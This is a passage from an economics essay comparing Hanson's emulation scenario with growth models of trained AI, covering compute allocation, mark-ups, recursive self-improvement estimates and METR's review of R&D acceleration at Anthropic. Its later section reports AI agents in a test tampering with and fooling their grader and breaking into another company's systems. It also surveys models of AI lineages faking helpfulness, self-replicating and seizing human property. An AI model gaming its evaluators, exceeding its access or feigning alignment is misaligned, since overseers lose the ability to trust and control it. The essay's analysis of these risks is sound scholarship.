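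The objection is right about the story, since a chip cannot do two things at once. Headcounts that assign a whole training cluster to running copies describe a company that has stopped training. It does not affect the formula for increasing returns, in which q already divides the chips between the two uses, much as GATE's planner does. Suppose each generation trains on a share q of the chips for a fixed period, and the remaining chips run it. Output is then proportional to

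(1 − q) × q^c × K^(1+c)

The division of chips affects only the first two factors. When c is 1, an even split between training and customers is best. With 30 percent for training and 60 percent for customers, output is 28 percent lower than with an even split, but doubling the number of chips still quadruples output.

Rapid growth in the number of chips also eases the conflict. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity equaled 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have served customers with as much capacity as it had in total a year earlier and still had more than three-quarters of its chips left for research and training. Developers also use a smaller share of their chips to serve customers than the magazine guessed, about half at OpenAI in 2025 and less than a third at Anthropic in early 2026.

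The conflict is harder to avoid for a company whose copies do AI research, because each copy uses chips that could otherwise run the experiments it is supposed to design. Inference Magazine argues that the company should run no copies at all if their ideas are no better than those of the best people. That seems too strong, because copies could also write code and analyse results, but the competition for chips is a reason to expect fewer AI researchers than all the available chips could run.

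### Mark-ups and the number of suppliers

In the growth models discussed so far, competitive firms pay each input its marginal product. They cannot do this when output is proportional to I × T^c. Doubling inference doubles output, so paying for inference compute at its marginal product uses up all the revenue. Paying for training on the same terms would take another c times the revenue, so when c is 1, total payments would be twice the economy's output.

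Once a model has been trained, each additional copy costs only the hardware it runs on. If competition pushes the price down to that marginal cost, the developer's revenue won't cover the cost of training. A developer that expects this will not train the model, so it has to be able to charge a mark-up. Inference Magazine likewise says that developers must spread the cost of training and experiments over their profit margins on inference.

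Anthropic's accounts show how large the mark-up can be. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. If less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill went to serving customers, revenue was more than five times that cost. Yet Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million over the same six months, according to Parekh, because the margin also had to pay for research, staff and everything else.

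Some of the cost of serving customers is also becoming fixed. Anthropic has signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion by Tully's count, and must pay 70 percent of that whether or not it uses the capacity. If demand disappoints, it will be paying for idle chips, and serving another customer on them will cost almost nothing extra. A company in that position is tempted to cut prices to any level that brings in some money, which makes the cost of training even harder to recover.

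Large fixed costs favour a small number of suppliers. The developer with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer, so it can undercut smaller rivals or train a better model for the same price. A newcomer must spend billions before its first sale. The supply of chips is also concentrated. Anthropic gets much of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in the company, buy its products and compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

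The leading companies are close together, though the argument above alone might suggest that one company would have taken the whole market by now. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic in first place led OpenAI in fourth by 22 points in March 2026 on a leaderboard that rates models by human votes. With that gap, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53 percent of the time.

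Followers can catch up because much of the fixed cost goes to finding out what works. A follower that needed none of the experiments could have matched OpenAI's 2024 models for about the $500 million that the final runs cost, instead of $5 billion. Followers can learn from publications and rumours, or train on the leader's output. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. If followers do save on experiments, final runs should make up a larger share of their R&D spending than of the leader's. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is about the same, and three companies are too few to show whether followers save in this way.

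Open-weight models put more direct pressure on the mark-up. Anyone with chips can run one and sell its work for little more than the cost of the hardware, without paying for its training. A closed developer can then charge much more only for work the open model does worse. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of one technology company called the risk of business customers switching to cheaper models "existential". Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of ability, and has to keep building better models or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' other software.

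Hanson foresaw both illicit and voluntary copying. He warned in 1994 that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies. In the interview, he expected some emulations to offer themselves as "open source", free to copy and ready to do any task. One excellent open-source lawyer could end the training mark-up in contract law more or less permanently, because no rival could train a human mind to be much better. An open-weight model ends the mark-up only for the work it can do. The leading developers can charge the mark-up again for a better model, as long as customers will pay enough for the improvement to cover another round of training.

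## Whether machine workers improve their own technology

Developers keep finding better ways to train and run their models, which takes work. Hanson's main growth model leaves this work out and assumes that technology improves at fixed rates that don't depend on it. In the model, the price of computers would halve every two years even if half of all machine workers designed chips.

An emulation's ability is fixed as well. Hanson expected an accurate emulation to do any mental task the original brain could. Faster hardware lets an emulated engineer finish her work sooner, and she can learn a new trade, but she stays as clever as she was before the scan.

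### Learning by doing

Hanson tried one alternative, in which technology improves with experience. General technology rises with the economy's total past output, and computer prices fall with the total past use of computers. He set the strength of both effects so that an economy without machine workers behaves as before, doubling every 16 years while computer prices halve every two. The learning effect for computers has to be very strong to achieve this, with each doubling of experience cutting their price by 46 percent. Steady growth is then

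g = αn / (1 − β − 0.232 − γ / 0.1106)

where α, β and γ are again the exponents on human labour, other capital and computers, and n is the growth rate of the human population. As machines take over work, part of the exponent on human labour moves to computers. The table shows how long the economy takes to double as this happens. Hanson gives most of the figures, and the rest follow from his formulas.

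| Exponent on human labour | Exponent on computers | Doubling time if technology improves at outside rates | Doubling time if technology improves with experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 16 years | 16 years |
| 0.245 | 0.025 | 15 years | 8 years |
| 0.241 | 0.029 | 14 years | 13 months |
| 0.24 | 0.03 | 14 years | None; growth keeps accelerating |
| 0 | 0.27 | 18 months | None; growth keeps accelerating |

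The last column changes so abruptly because, as people buy more computers, experience lowers the price and the same spending buys even more of them. This multiplies the effect of computers on growth about ninefold. Moving 0.01 of the exponent from people to computers therefore subtracts 0.09 from the denominator, which starts at only 0.087.

In Hanson's version with many types of job, the same shift raises the share of jobs done by machines from about 7 percent to about 11 percent. Growth would then start to accelerate while people still did almost nine-tenths of the jobs.

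Hanson went back to outside rates for the rest of the paper to keep his estimates conservative. He did not want anyone to suspect that his dramatic results came from a peculiar feature of the model, and he acknowledged at the end that he had probably underestimated the effects. The caution was sensible because the result depends on a small difference between much larger numbers, and Hanson had chosen the learning effects to fit the trends instead of measuring them. If something other than experience caused part of the fall in computer prices, the point at which growth accelerates would be further away.

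In this variant, technology improves as a by-product of ordinary production, and nobody does research. Later papers focus on research, particularly research on AI done by AI systems.

### Software that improves software

AI researchers can make AI software more efficient, and with more efficient software a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the algebra behind recent models of this loop. It starts from an equation of the same form as Erdil and Besiroglu's:

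growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^φ

A is now the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. As before, λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress and φ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, research labour is the compute they run on, C, times the efficiency of their software, so L = C × A. Substituting this for L gives

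growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − φ)

With a fixed number of chips, C is constant, and growth accelerates if λ is greater than φ. Suppose λ is 0.8. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, which makes research 1.74 times as productive. If φ is 0.5, each further percentage gain is 1.41 times as hard to find, so growth is 23 percent faster after each doubling. If φ is 1, each gain is twice as hard to find, and growth slows by 13 percent with each doubling.

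This condition is harder to meet than Erdil and Besiroglu's, λ/φ + β > 1, because nobody in Ord's version buys more chips, so λ/φ has to exceed 1 on its own. Erdil and Besiroglu used an estimate of 0.32 for US research as a whole. The central estimates Tadepalli lists for software are higher, at 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, though each has a wide range. They may be higher because AI is a young field with many easy ideas left, in which case the ratio could fall as researchers use them up.

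Ord points out that these equations describe a "labour explosion" and not an intelligence explosion, since the researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. The loop closely resembles Hanson's population explosion, with better software in place of cheaper computers. Hanson's assumption that technology improves at rates set outside the model counts as changed, because research within the model now produces the improvement.

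Ord traces the loop to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published a simple version in 1985, before any of Hanson's work on emulation economics. Solomonoff imagined AI systems taking over the job of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes them two years, they then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. Emulated chip designers would fit this story well, because emulations improve only by running faster.

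Ord's main objection to such stories is that each round of improvement takes time, a delay he calls generation time. Somebody has to test the new idea, train the next model or build the next chip before the improvement can help anyone find another. If a round never takes less than a month, there are at most twelve in a year, and the total improvement stays finite however large each one is. Growth can still be faster than exponential. An equation that would reach infinity if improvement were continuous gives doubly exponential growth when each round has a fixed length, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

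More copies do not necessarily shorten a round of self-improvement. A million extra researchers may find a better training method, but they still have to wait for the training run. Ord therefore considers growth without a vertical asymptote the default outcome of a successful self-improvement loop.

### More workers or better workers

Ord's derivation assumes that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli asks what happens before that, while some research tasks are still beyond AI, and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of work that AI gets from a unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Capability is the share of research tasks that it can do at all. A 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. With chips and human staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both of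 these conditions hold:

λη > φ (efficiency)

λμ > (1 − σ)φ (capability)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli assumes is below one. If η is 1, the efficiency condition is the same as Ord's.

If only efficiency improves fast enough, the company ends up with an enormous number of AI researchers who can do only some of the work. The remaining tasks limit total research effort to

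human researchers / (share of tasks only people can do)^(1 / (1 − σ))

Tadepalli takes a σ of 0.61 from GATE. At that value, the limit is about six times the human effort when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90 percent. Even so, because ideas keep getting harder to find, progress eventually slows unless the human share shrinks quickly enough to keep raising the limit.

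If capability alone improves fast enough, the limit rises but the company has too few AI researchers to make use of it. The same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so each task gets less compute. Total research effort can never exceed the combined effort of the human researchers and the AI researchers those chips can run.

Tadepalli then estimates both conditions from recent data. AI efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by that of the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, and anything above 1 meets the condition. At 1.07, doubling research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep the loop going.

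The evidence for capability comes from METR, which measures the longest software and research tasks, in human working time, that models complete half of the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the trend to better software and the rest to more training compute, and estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people. The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, well above 1.

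Both estimates are very uncertain. The 95 percent intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, and both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading the last figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two is more robust, holding in 80 percent of simulations.

Evidence about how fast efficiency improves is poor. Prices of open-weight models imply that AI companies need about 3.2 times less compute each year to reach a given score on a science test, after allowing for better chips. But one study that Tadepalli cites found that nearly all the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. The remaining changes raised efficiency by only about 9 percent a year. If that were the right figure for an explosion with a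 fixed number of chips, efficiency returns would be about 0.1, and the feedback loop would die out. Tadepalli averages this estimate with three higher ones.

The distinction between more workers and better workers is also less clear than the two conditions suggest. Tadepalli counts better work on a task that AI can already do as efficiency, so a model that writes code twice as good counts as two models. This equivalence is easier to accept for a single task than for all of a researcher's work. It still leaves out AI with better judgement than any person about which research to pursue, which some forecasters consider most important.

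Emulated researchers could do every research task that their originals could, so no task would require biological people, and the capability condition would be met automatically. The loop would then depend entirely on efficiency, where emulations are at a disadvantage because their programmers have less freedom to change the software. Developers of trained models have to meet both conditions, but they are free to change anything about the worker that helps.

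### Whether research runs out of chips

Researchers usually have to test their ideas for better training methods, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli's model and Ord's equation both leave out this use of compute. If nothing can replace experiments, a company with a million AI researchers but only enough chips for a hundred experiments will learn little more than can be learned from those hundred experiments.

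Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far researchers can make up for scarce compute. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the decade, and they examined how much more compute per employee the companies used in response. If pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute and companies then use 2 percent more compute per employee, the elasticity of substitution is 2.

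An elasticity above 1 means researchers can make up for scarce compute fairly well, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. The condition for an explosion is then Ord's, λ > φ. If the elasticity is below 1, compute limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if new ideas became easier to find as technology improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

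They estimated the elasticity in two ways and got opposite answers. It was 2.58 when they measured research compute in arithmetic operations, and −0.10 when they measured it as the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

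The estimates disagree because an operation became much cheaper relative to a researcher's pay, while a full-size experiment became more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute is measured in operations, this looks like companies replacing an expensive input with a cheap one. But if it is measured in full-size experiments, companies probably cannot do without it, since they spent a growing share on it even as its price rose.

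Neither estimate is secure. Accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if operations were the right measure. In one check, a different way of calculating compute prices lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but these two values fall on opposite sides of the threshold that determines whether an explosion is possible.

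The estimate based on experiments uses worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if it did. By contrast, Denain and Wu's estimates for OpenAI in the same year suggest that about nine dollars went to experiments and other research computing for every dollar spent on the final runs of released models. The size of the ratio would not affect the elasticity if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

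Both estimates also describe human researchers, because Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025. AI researchers might be better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If they kept improving, the same chips would support more research progress and the ceiling would rise.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, staff from METR, an outside group, spent eleven weeks examining this feedback loop at Anthropic, which was already using AI heavily in its research. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been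 surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

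METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace exactly doubled, AI would have added 80 percent to the old pace and everything else 20 percent. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

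These findings fit Tadepalli's model of partly automated research. In that model, with λ at 1 and no extra staff, AI must be able to do at least 24 percent of research tasks before the pace of progress can double. A self-sustaining loop would also require progress to keep accelerating with no new chips or staff, whereas Anthropic's spending on compute roughly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026. Even with training compute ruled out, the additional chips that ran experiments and AI researchers may still have contributed.

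The index also measures what models can do, so it is weaker evidence about efficiency, which Tadepalli thinks is the more likely obstacle. It covers tasks that a computer can grade, and METR acknowledges that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

Readers outside Anthropic cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

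METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk but, unlike the company, finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders would have found the acceleration hard to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the scores of publicly released models alone are compatible with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the scores of models that Anthropic had kept for internal use are included.

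METR found no compute or data bottleneck holding back Anthropic's progress. This is some evidence against the lower of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, because if extra researchers were useless without extra experiments, AI labour could hardly have sped up progress as much as METR believes. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether its AI researchers got by with fewer experiments or the company bought enough chips to run more.

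## Workers with human wants and workers that are owned

Anthropic can add AI researchers by running more copies of its model. The copies aren't paid and have no say in whether they are run. But in Hanson's 1994 scenario, a worker can be added only if the worker agrees to be copied, and his prediction that wages would fall depends on how people would make that choice.

### The lawyer who agrees to be copied

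Hanson's contract lawyer agrees to be copied if a copy could earn enough for its life to seem worth living. In the simplest case, an investor offers to pay for the copy, and she does not care whether more people like her exist. The lawyer would keep her painting, spouse and job, and the copy would start from scratch.

If nobody offers to pay, the copy can start life in debt for its brain and body, provided wages exceed this minimum by enough to repay the loan. Hanson then added the lawyer's feelings about copies, which raise or lower her reservation wage because copies would be company for her but also compete for her work.

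Suppose a copy's hardware costs $15,000 a year, including loan repayments, and she wants at least $5,000 a year on top of that. If contract lawyers earn $100,000, she and the lender both gain from each new copy, so copying continues until pay falls to $20,000.

Hanson conceded that some uploads, perhaps most, would refuse to reason this way. Their refusal would not protect wages, because copies of one willing lawyer could supply the whole market. He required only "a few" willing people, enough that they could not conspire to keep pay high. Lawyers who hold out for more lose their jobs, even though the number of contract lawyers rises. Many of those working are copies of one woman.

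The argument depends on the least demanding capable person, so pointing to what most people want does little to refute it. Law and credit are stronger objections, because a government could forbid copying and lenders will not pay for copies who can walk away from their debts. Hanson suggested that lenders could refuse anyone whose fellow copies had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole family of copies at once, but he noted that the law would have to allow this.

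### How copying changes what workers want

Hanson expected fast copying to change the values of the workforce. Selection acts on human values too, but slowly. His example was the Hutterites, a US religious group that had averaged nine children per family for a century and was still a small minority. An upload's copies inherit her values almost exactly and can multiply much faster than any family, so a preference that leads to more copies could spread through a trade before conditions changed again. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with "extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay.

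Hanson expected selection among uploads to favour whatever values gave a line of copies the highest long-term financial return, including the return on new skills and on rest. The winners would give up luxuries that did not make them more productive. An upload who copied herself for the pleasure of company would become more numerous for a while and then lose ground to those who invested better.

They would also see death differently. Many people would refuse to make a copy of themselves that had a small chance of a large success and would otherwise run out of money and lose its hardware. Hanson thought selection would favour those who considered losing such a copy little worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking.

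### Caplan's objection

Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason, thought selection would undermine Hanson's description of emulations as ordinary people. In a 2016 Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, he asked why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint. Much of the book predicts emulations' behavior by analogy with people today, so most of its details would be wrong if employers chose such workers.

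Caplan (2016) later gave his reasoning in five steps. Most people, and therefore the law, would not regard emulations as human. Humans would at first choose whose brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, so they could choose to enslave them. An employer's only selfish reason not to enslave workers is uncertainty about what they can do. Employers could remove that uncertainty by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives and watching the results. Slavery would then persist, because kinder treatment would cost more as the workforce grew and copies of people chosen for docility would not rebel. In Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan added that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners need not spend money frightening them. He doubted that emulations would be conscious, and so considered this a great outcome for humans.

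Hanson replied in several blog posts. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he allowed that emulations might be somewhat more submissive than today's workers and work longer hours. But he pointed out that men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that historians still understand them by comparison with modern people. He also argued that threats of pain are useful mainly in routine physical work, and that emulations would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates by torture.

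He then read some of the economic literature on slavery and concluded in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, that most owners would do at least as well with a debtor as with a slave. Complete control suited mines and plantations, but complex jobs depend on judgement and motivation. In personality research, docility is associated with neuroticism, which makes people less productive. Records of slave prices in the American South show that buyers valued artisan skills, but he found no data on docility. The first scans would also destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will, according to *Caplan Debate Status*, also on Overcoming Bias.

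The availability of volunteers gives limited protection against slavery. Hanson acknowledged that if slavery were legal, copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole sector, just as copies of a single willing lawyer could. The outcome would depend on which arrangement gets the most work for the money, and neither Hanson nor Caplan has evidence about workers whom an employer can copy, test and restore to an earlier state. Hanson's 1994 essay was closer to Caplan's view than his later replies were. Besides expecting lenders to look for pliable people, he feared that someone would use drugs or torture to change uploads' values, rerunning the experiment from the same starting point until it worked.

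The dispute matters more for ownership than for wages. In the example, a free lawyer costs $20,000 a year and an enslaved one costs at least $15,000, but the enslaved lawyer's owner keeps everything the lawyer earns above her costs. The owner of a trained model likewise keeps what the model earns above its costs. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, Caplan therefore expected only a modest difference between emulations and other AI.

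### The same law practice with a trained model

Hanson briefly considered owned workers in 1994. He wrote that having "loyal human-level A.I.s" could be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, and that the owner would have hardly any reason to work except for pleasure. Most growth models of trained AI describe this case.

If a trained model replaces the lawyer, nobody has to ask whether another copy's life would be worth living or find a person who will accept low pay. The owner decides how many copies to run, pays for their hardware and receives their earnings. The $5,000 that each emulated lawyer kept goes to the owner, or to clients if competing owners cut their prices.

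The number of copies now depends on who owns them. Suppose 1,000 copies each earn $20,000 a year, and adding one more would lower what each earns by $10. An independent emulated lawyer who agrees to be copied loses only $10 a year. Someone who owns all 1,000 copies loses $10,000, about twice what the new copy would earn above its hardware costs. A single owner therefore stops copying sooner than independent lawyers would. Competing owners keep copying until a copy's income covers only its hardware and whatever mark-up pays for training. The assumption that workers' wants limit copying counts as changed, because the owner's profit now sets the limit.

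*GATE* has a planner acting for one representative household instead of separate owners. Its "digital workers" are amounts of compute with no savings or reservation wage. Epoch AI used a planner to avoid making arbitrary choices about market structure. This keeps the model manageable, but the results are the same whether everyone owns some machine workers or a single company owns them all. The model also leaves out people's choice between consumption and leisure.

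### Who saves, who buys and who counts

Emulations can save, and in Hanson's scenario selection favours those who invest best. He therefore told readers who did not want to be copied to expect their descendants' share of the world's wealth to shrink. A trained model's earnings, by contrast, belong to people, directly or through companies they own, so all saving comes from humans even if the number of machine workers grows a thousandfold.

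Emulations also buy things. When a reader of Caplan's review asked what emulations would produce and why, Hanson answered in the Econlib comments that they would mostly make what they need to subsist, such as computers, energy, cooling and communication. Trained models need many of the same things, but their owners buy those things as business inputs, so final demand consists of human consumption and investment in more capital.

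This changes what income per head means. The table compares two economies, each with 100 people who get $100,000 each from other property and 900 machine workers that each earn $20,000 and need $15,000 of hardware and power. It assumes that the machine workers do the same work in both economies.

| | Emulations, counted as people | Trained models, counted as equipment |
|---|---|---|
| People's income from other property | $10 million | $10 million |
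| Machine workers' earnings | $18 million | $18 million |
| Upkeep deducted as a business cost | None | $13.5 million |
| Total income | $28 million | $14.5 million |
| Number of heads | 1,000 | 100 |
| Income per head | $28,000 | $145,000 |

A growth model can therefore show sharply rising income per head where Hanson would describe a poor population, even though the machines and their output are the same in both accounts. The $145,000 is also only an average. If ten people own all the machine workers, each owner receives $450,000 a year from them, and the other ninety people receive nothing from them.

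Hanson proposed taxing uploads to compensate the people they displaced, but admitted in a footnote that, if each copy is counted, this would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich. A tax on a trained model's earnings falls instead on its owner or customers.

### Machines that do something else

Hanson's hundred AIs had to be "loyal", and growth models in which humans own the AIs usually assume this without comment. In these models, a trained AI does the work its owner intends, with no cost for supervision. An employer knows roughly what an emulated lawyer wants and can offer it to her. A trained AI needs no pay, but if training has given it an aim that differs from its owner's, paying it more will not make it do the intended work.

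The assumption already fails at times. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2026 test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in breaking into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) argues that even tiny departures from what owners intend could matter if machines make other machines. In its model, people own every firm. Machines produce both consumption goods and new machines, and each machine's software determines the split. In an efficient economy, each machine makes one replacement for itself and otherwise produces consumption goods.

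Suppose a software error leads some machines to make 1.01 replacements each, and the replacements inherit the error. If nothing checks them, their number doubles relative to the others about every 70 generations. Buyers who could read the software would pay less for these machines, and firms would stop using them. But if buyers see only a noisy signal of what each machine does, they rarely detect a small error. As errors get smaller, the price penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage in reproduction. Ely and Szentes prove that, however precise the noisy signal is, machines make only machines and humans consume nothing in the only stable outcome.

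Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), commenting on an earlier draft, suggested that rising costs might slow the self-promoting machines and that people could control them with a richer set of contracts. Owners can also pool information. An owner who knows that ten thousand machines run the same software can easily detect an excess of 1 percent in their average, though it is hard to detect in a single machine.

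*The Selfish Machine* objects more broadly that developers, like breeders, plan ahead and may select for docility and obedience even in a ruthless market. Caplan makes a similar argument about emulations, and developers can shape a trained model far more freely than an employer can choose among people. *The Selfish Machine* still accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies.

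Human-like workers would also threaten ownership because they could seize human property. Caplan calculated that if emulations live through about a hundred generations in one human year, even a 0.5 percent chance of seizure per generation comes to about 40 percent a year. In 1994, Hanson proposed as a remedy integrating uploads into the same society and institutions as everyone else. He warned that treating them as property might be especially unwise, and added in a footnote that a similar argument applies to AIs "capable of wanting to revolt".

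### AI agents in economic models

A few economists put aims or reproduction back into the machines. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines alike. Both absorb resources, supply labour and multiply at a rate that depends on how much they absorb, so a machine's electricity can count as either consumption or investment. Output is

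Y = T^α × (A_h × L_h + A_m × L_m)^(1−α)

T is a fixed input such as land or energy, L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. In the long run, each population stops growing when its members receive only what they need to subsist, s_h for a person and s_m for a machine. If people own all the land, having machines lets more people live once

(1 − α) × A_m / s_m > A_h / s_h

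With α at 0.3, a machine must do about 1.43 times as much work per dollar of upkeep as a person does. The machines then receive their subsistence, and people receive their own wages and all the rent from land. Korinek writes that people may own the machines in this outcome, or the machines may be "emancipated but broke". A free worker who earns only machine subsistence has nothing left for an owner to take, which is why Hanson's growth model could treat debt and ownership as equivalent.

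The two interpretations have different implications once machines can acquire land. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek 2018), machines might do so by being more productive or more patient than people, or by outwitting or overpowering them. At the extreme, they own everything and produce only for one another, so the economy does not need people even as customers. If machine productivity keeps rising, the human population and human wages fall towards zero unless people keep all the property, machines have no use for the fixed resources that human goods require, or machines need something that only human labour can provide.

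Korinek gets several results of the emulation scenario without assuming scanned brains or human personalities. The machine population grows until its members live at subsistence, patient machines accumulate wealth, and people who multiply more slowly may hold a shrinking share of it. These results require only that machines can keep resources and use them to multiply.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) go further and let one AI entity own all capital. It saves part of its output and spends the rest on its own goals, while people live on tax revenue. This could happen because AI systems accumulate resources for their own purposes, or because their few human owners already consume all they want. When people own the capital, a government can tax what they buy. The AI's spending is out of reach of a consumption tax, so the government has to tax its capital instead. In the simplest case the best yearly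 rate is

1 − β

where β is how much people value next year's wellbeing relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, the government takes 4 percent of the capital and output left after the AI's spending. The AI's goals do not affect this rate. With people less willing to postpone consumption and a net return of 20 percent, however, the best rate rises to about 11 percent. The harder problem is political, since the model assumes that a government can still collect taxes from an entity that owns everything.

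Hanson's selection of values returns most clearly in the model by Lo and Zhao. They study lineages of AI systems that share the same technology, multiply and compete for resources. A system can use everything it earns to multiply, or give up a fraction c to help people. Occasionally, with probability p per AI generation, a failure hits the whole lineage at once. If people offer no reward except repairs after such failures, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

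p / c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative. Here s, which is above one-half, is the probability that people repair a helpful system, while they repair an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The lineage's own capacity for repair, relative to people's, is h.

Suppose failures occur in 2 percent of generations, helping uses 10 percent of resources and s is 0.95. Selection then favours a lineage that helps 15 percent of the time if it cannot repair itself, and 4 percent of the time if its own repair capacity is a tenth of human capacity. If its capacity is about a fifth of human capacity, helpfulness disappears however accurately people choose what to repair. Even when selection favours some helping, it can be too little for the human population to survive.

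People can instead restrict the spread of systems that they judge unhelpful, but harsh penalties may backfire. In one example, evaluators are wrong 10 percent of the time, and faking helpfulness uses 15 percent of a system's resources. Truly helpful systems do best only if the penalty cuts an offender's reproduction by between about 12 and 56 percent. With a harsher penalty, systems that fake helpfulness do better, because evaluators sometimes punish helpful ones by mistake. If control then ends and people repair all systems alike, helpfulness declines. If helping takes 5 percent of a system's resources and there are 50 AI generations in a human one, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8 percent of its earlier level within a human generation.

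Lo and Zhao do not cite Hanson in their review of earlier work, and selection works differently in their model. Hanson's lawyer has to earn the price of her next copy, so selection keeps her useful to whoever pays her. Lo and Zhao take the income of AI systems as given and do not model production or consumption, so they cannot determine whether selfish systems would keep earning as the people who buy their services became fewer. Korinek's machine-only economy suggests that these systems could, by selling to other machines.

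## From subsistence wages to the price of compute

People who live by working have to compete with machine workers, no matter who owns the machines. In both Hanson's 1994 scenario and his growth model, this competition lowers pay. Readers often remember the prediction as a fall to subsistence, but "subsistence" has two meanings here because people and machines need different things to keep going.

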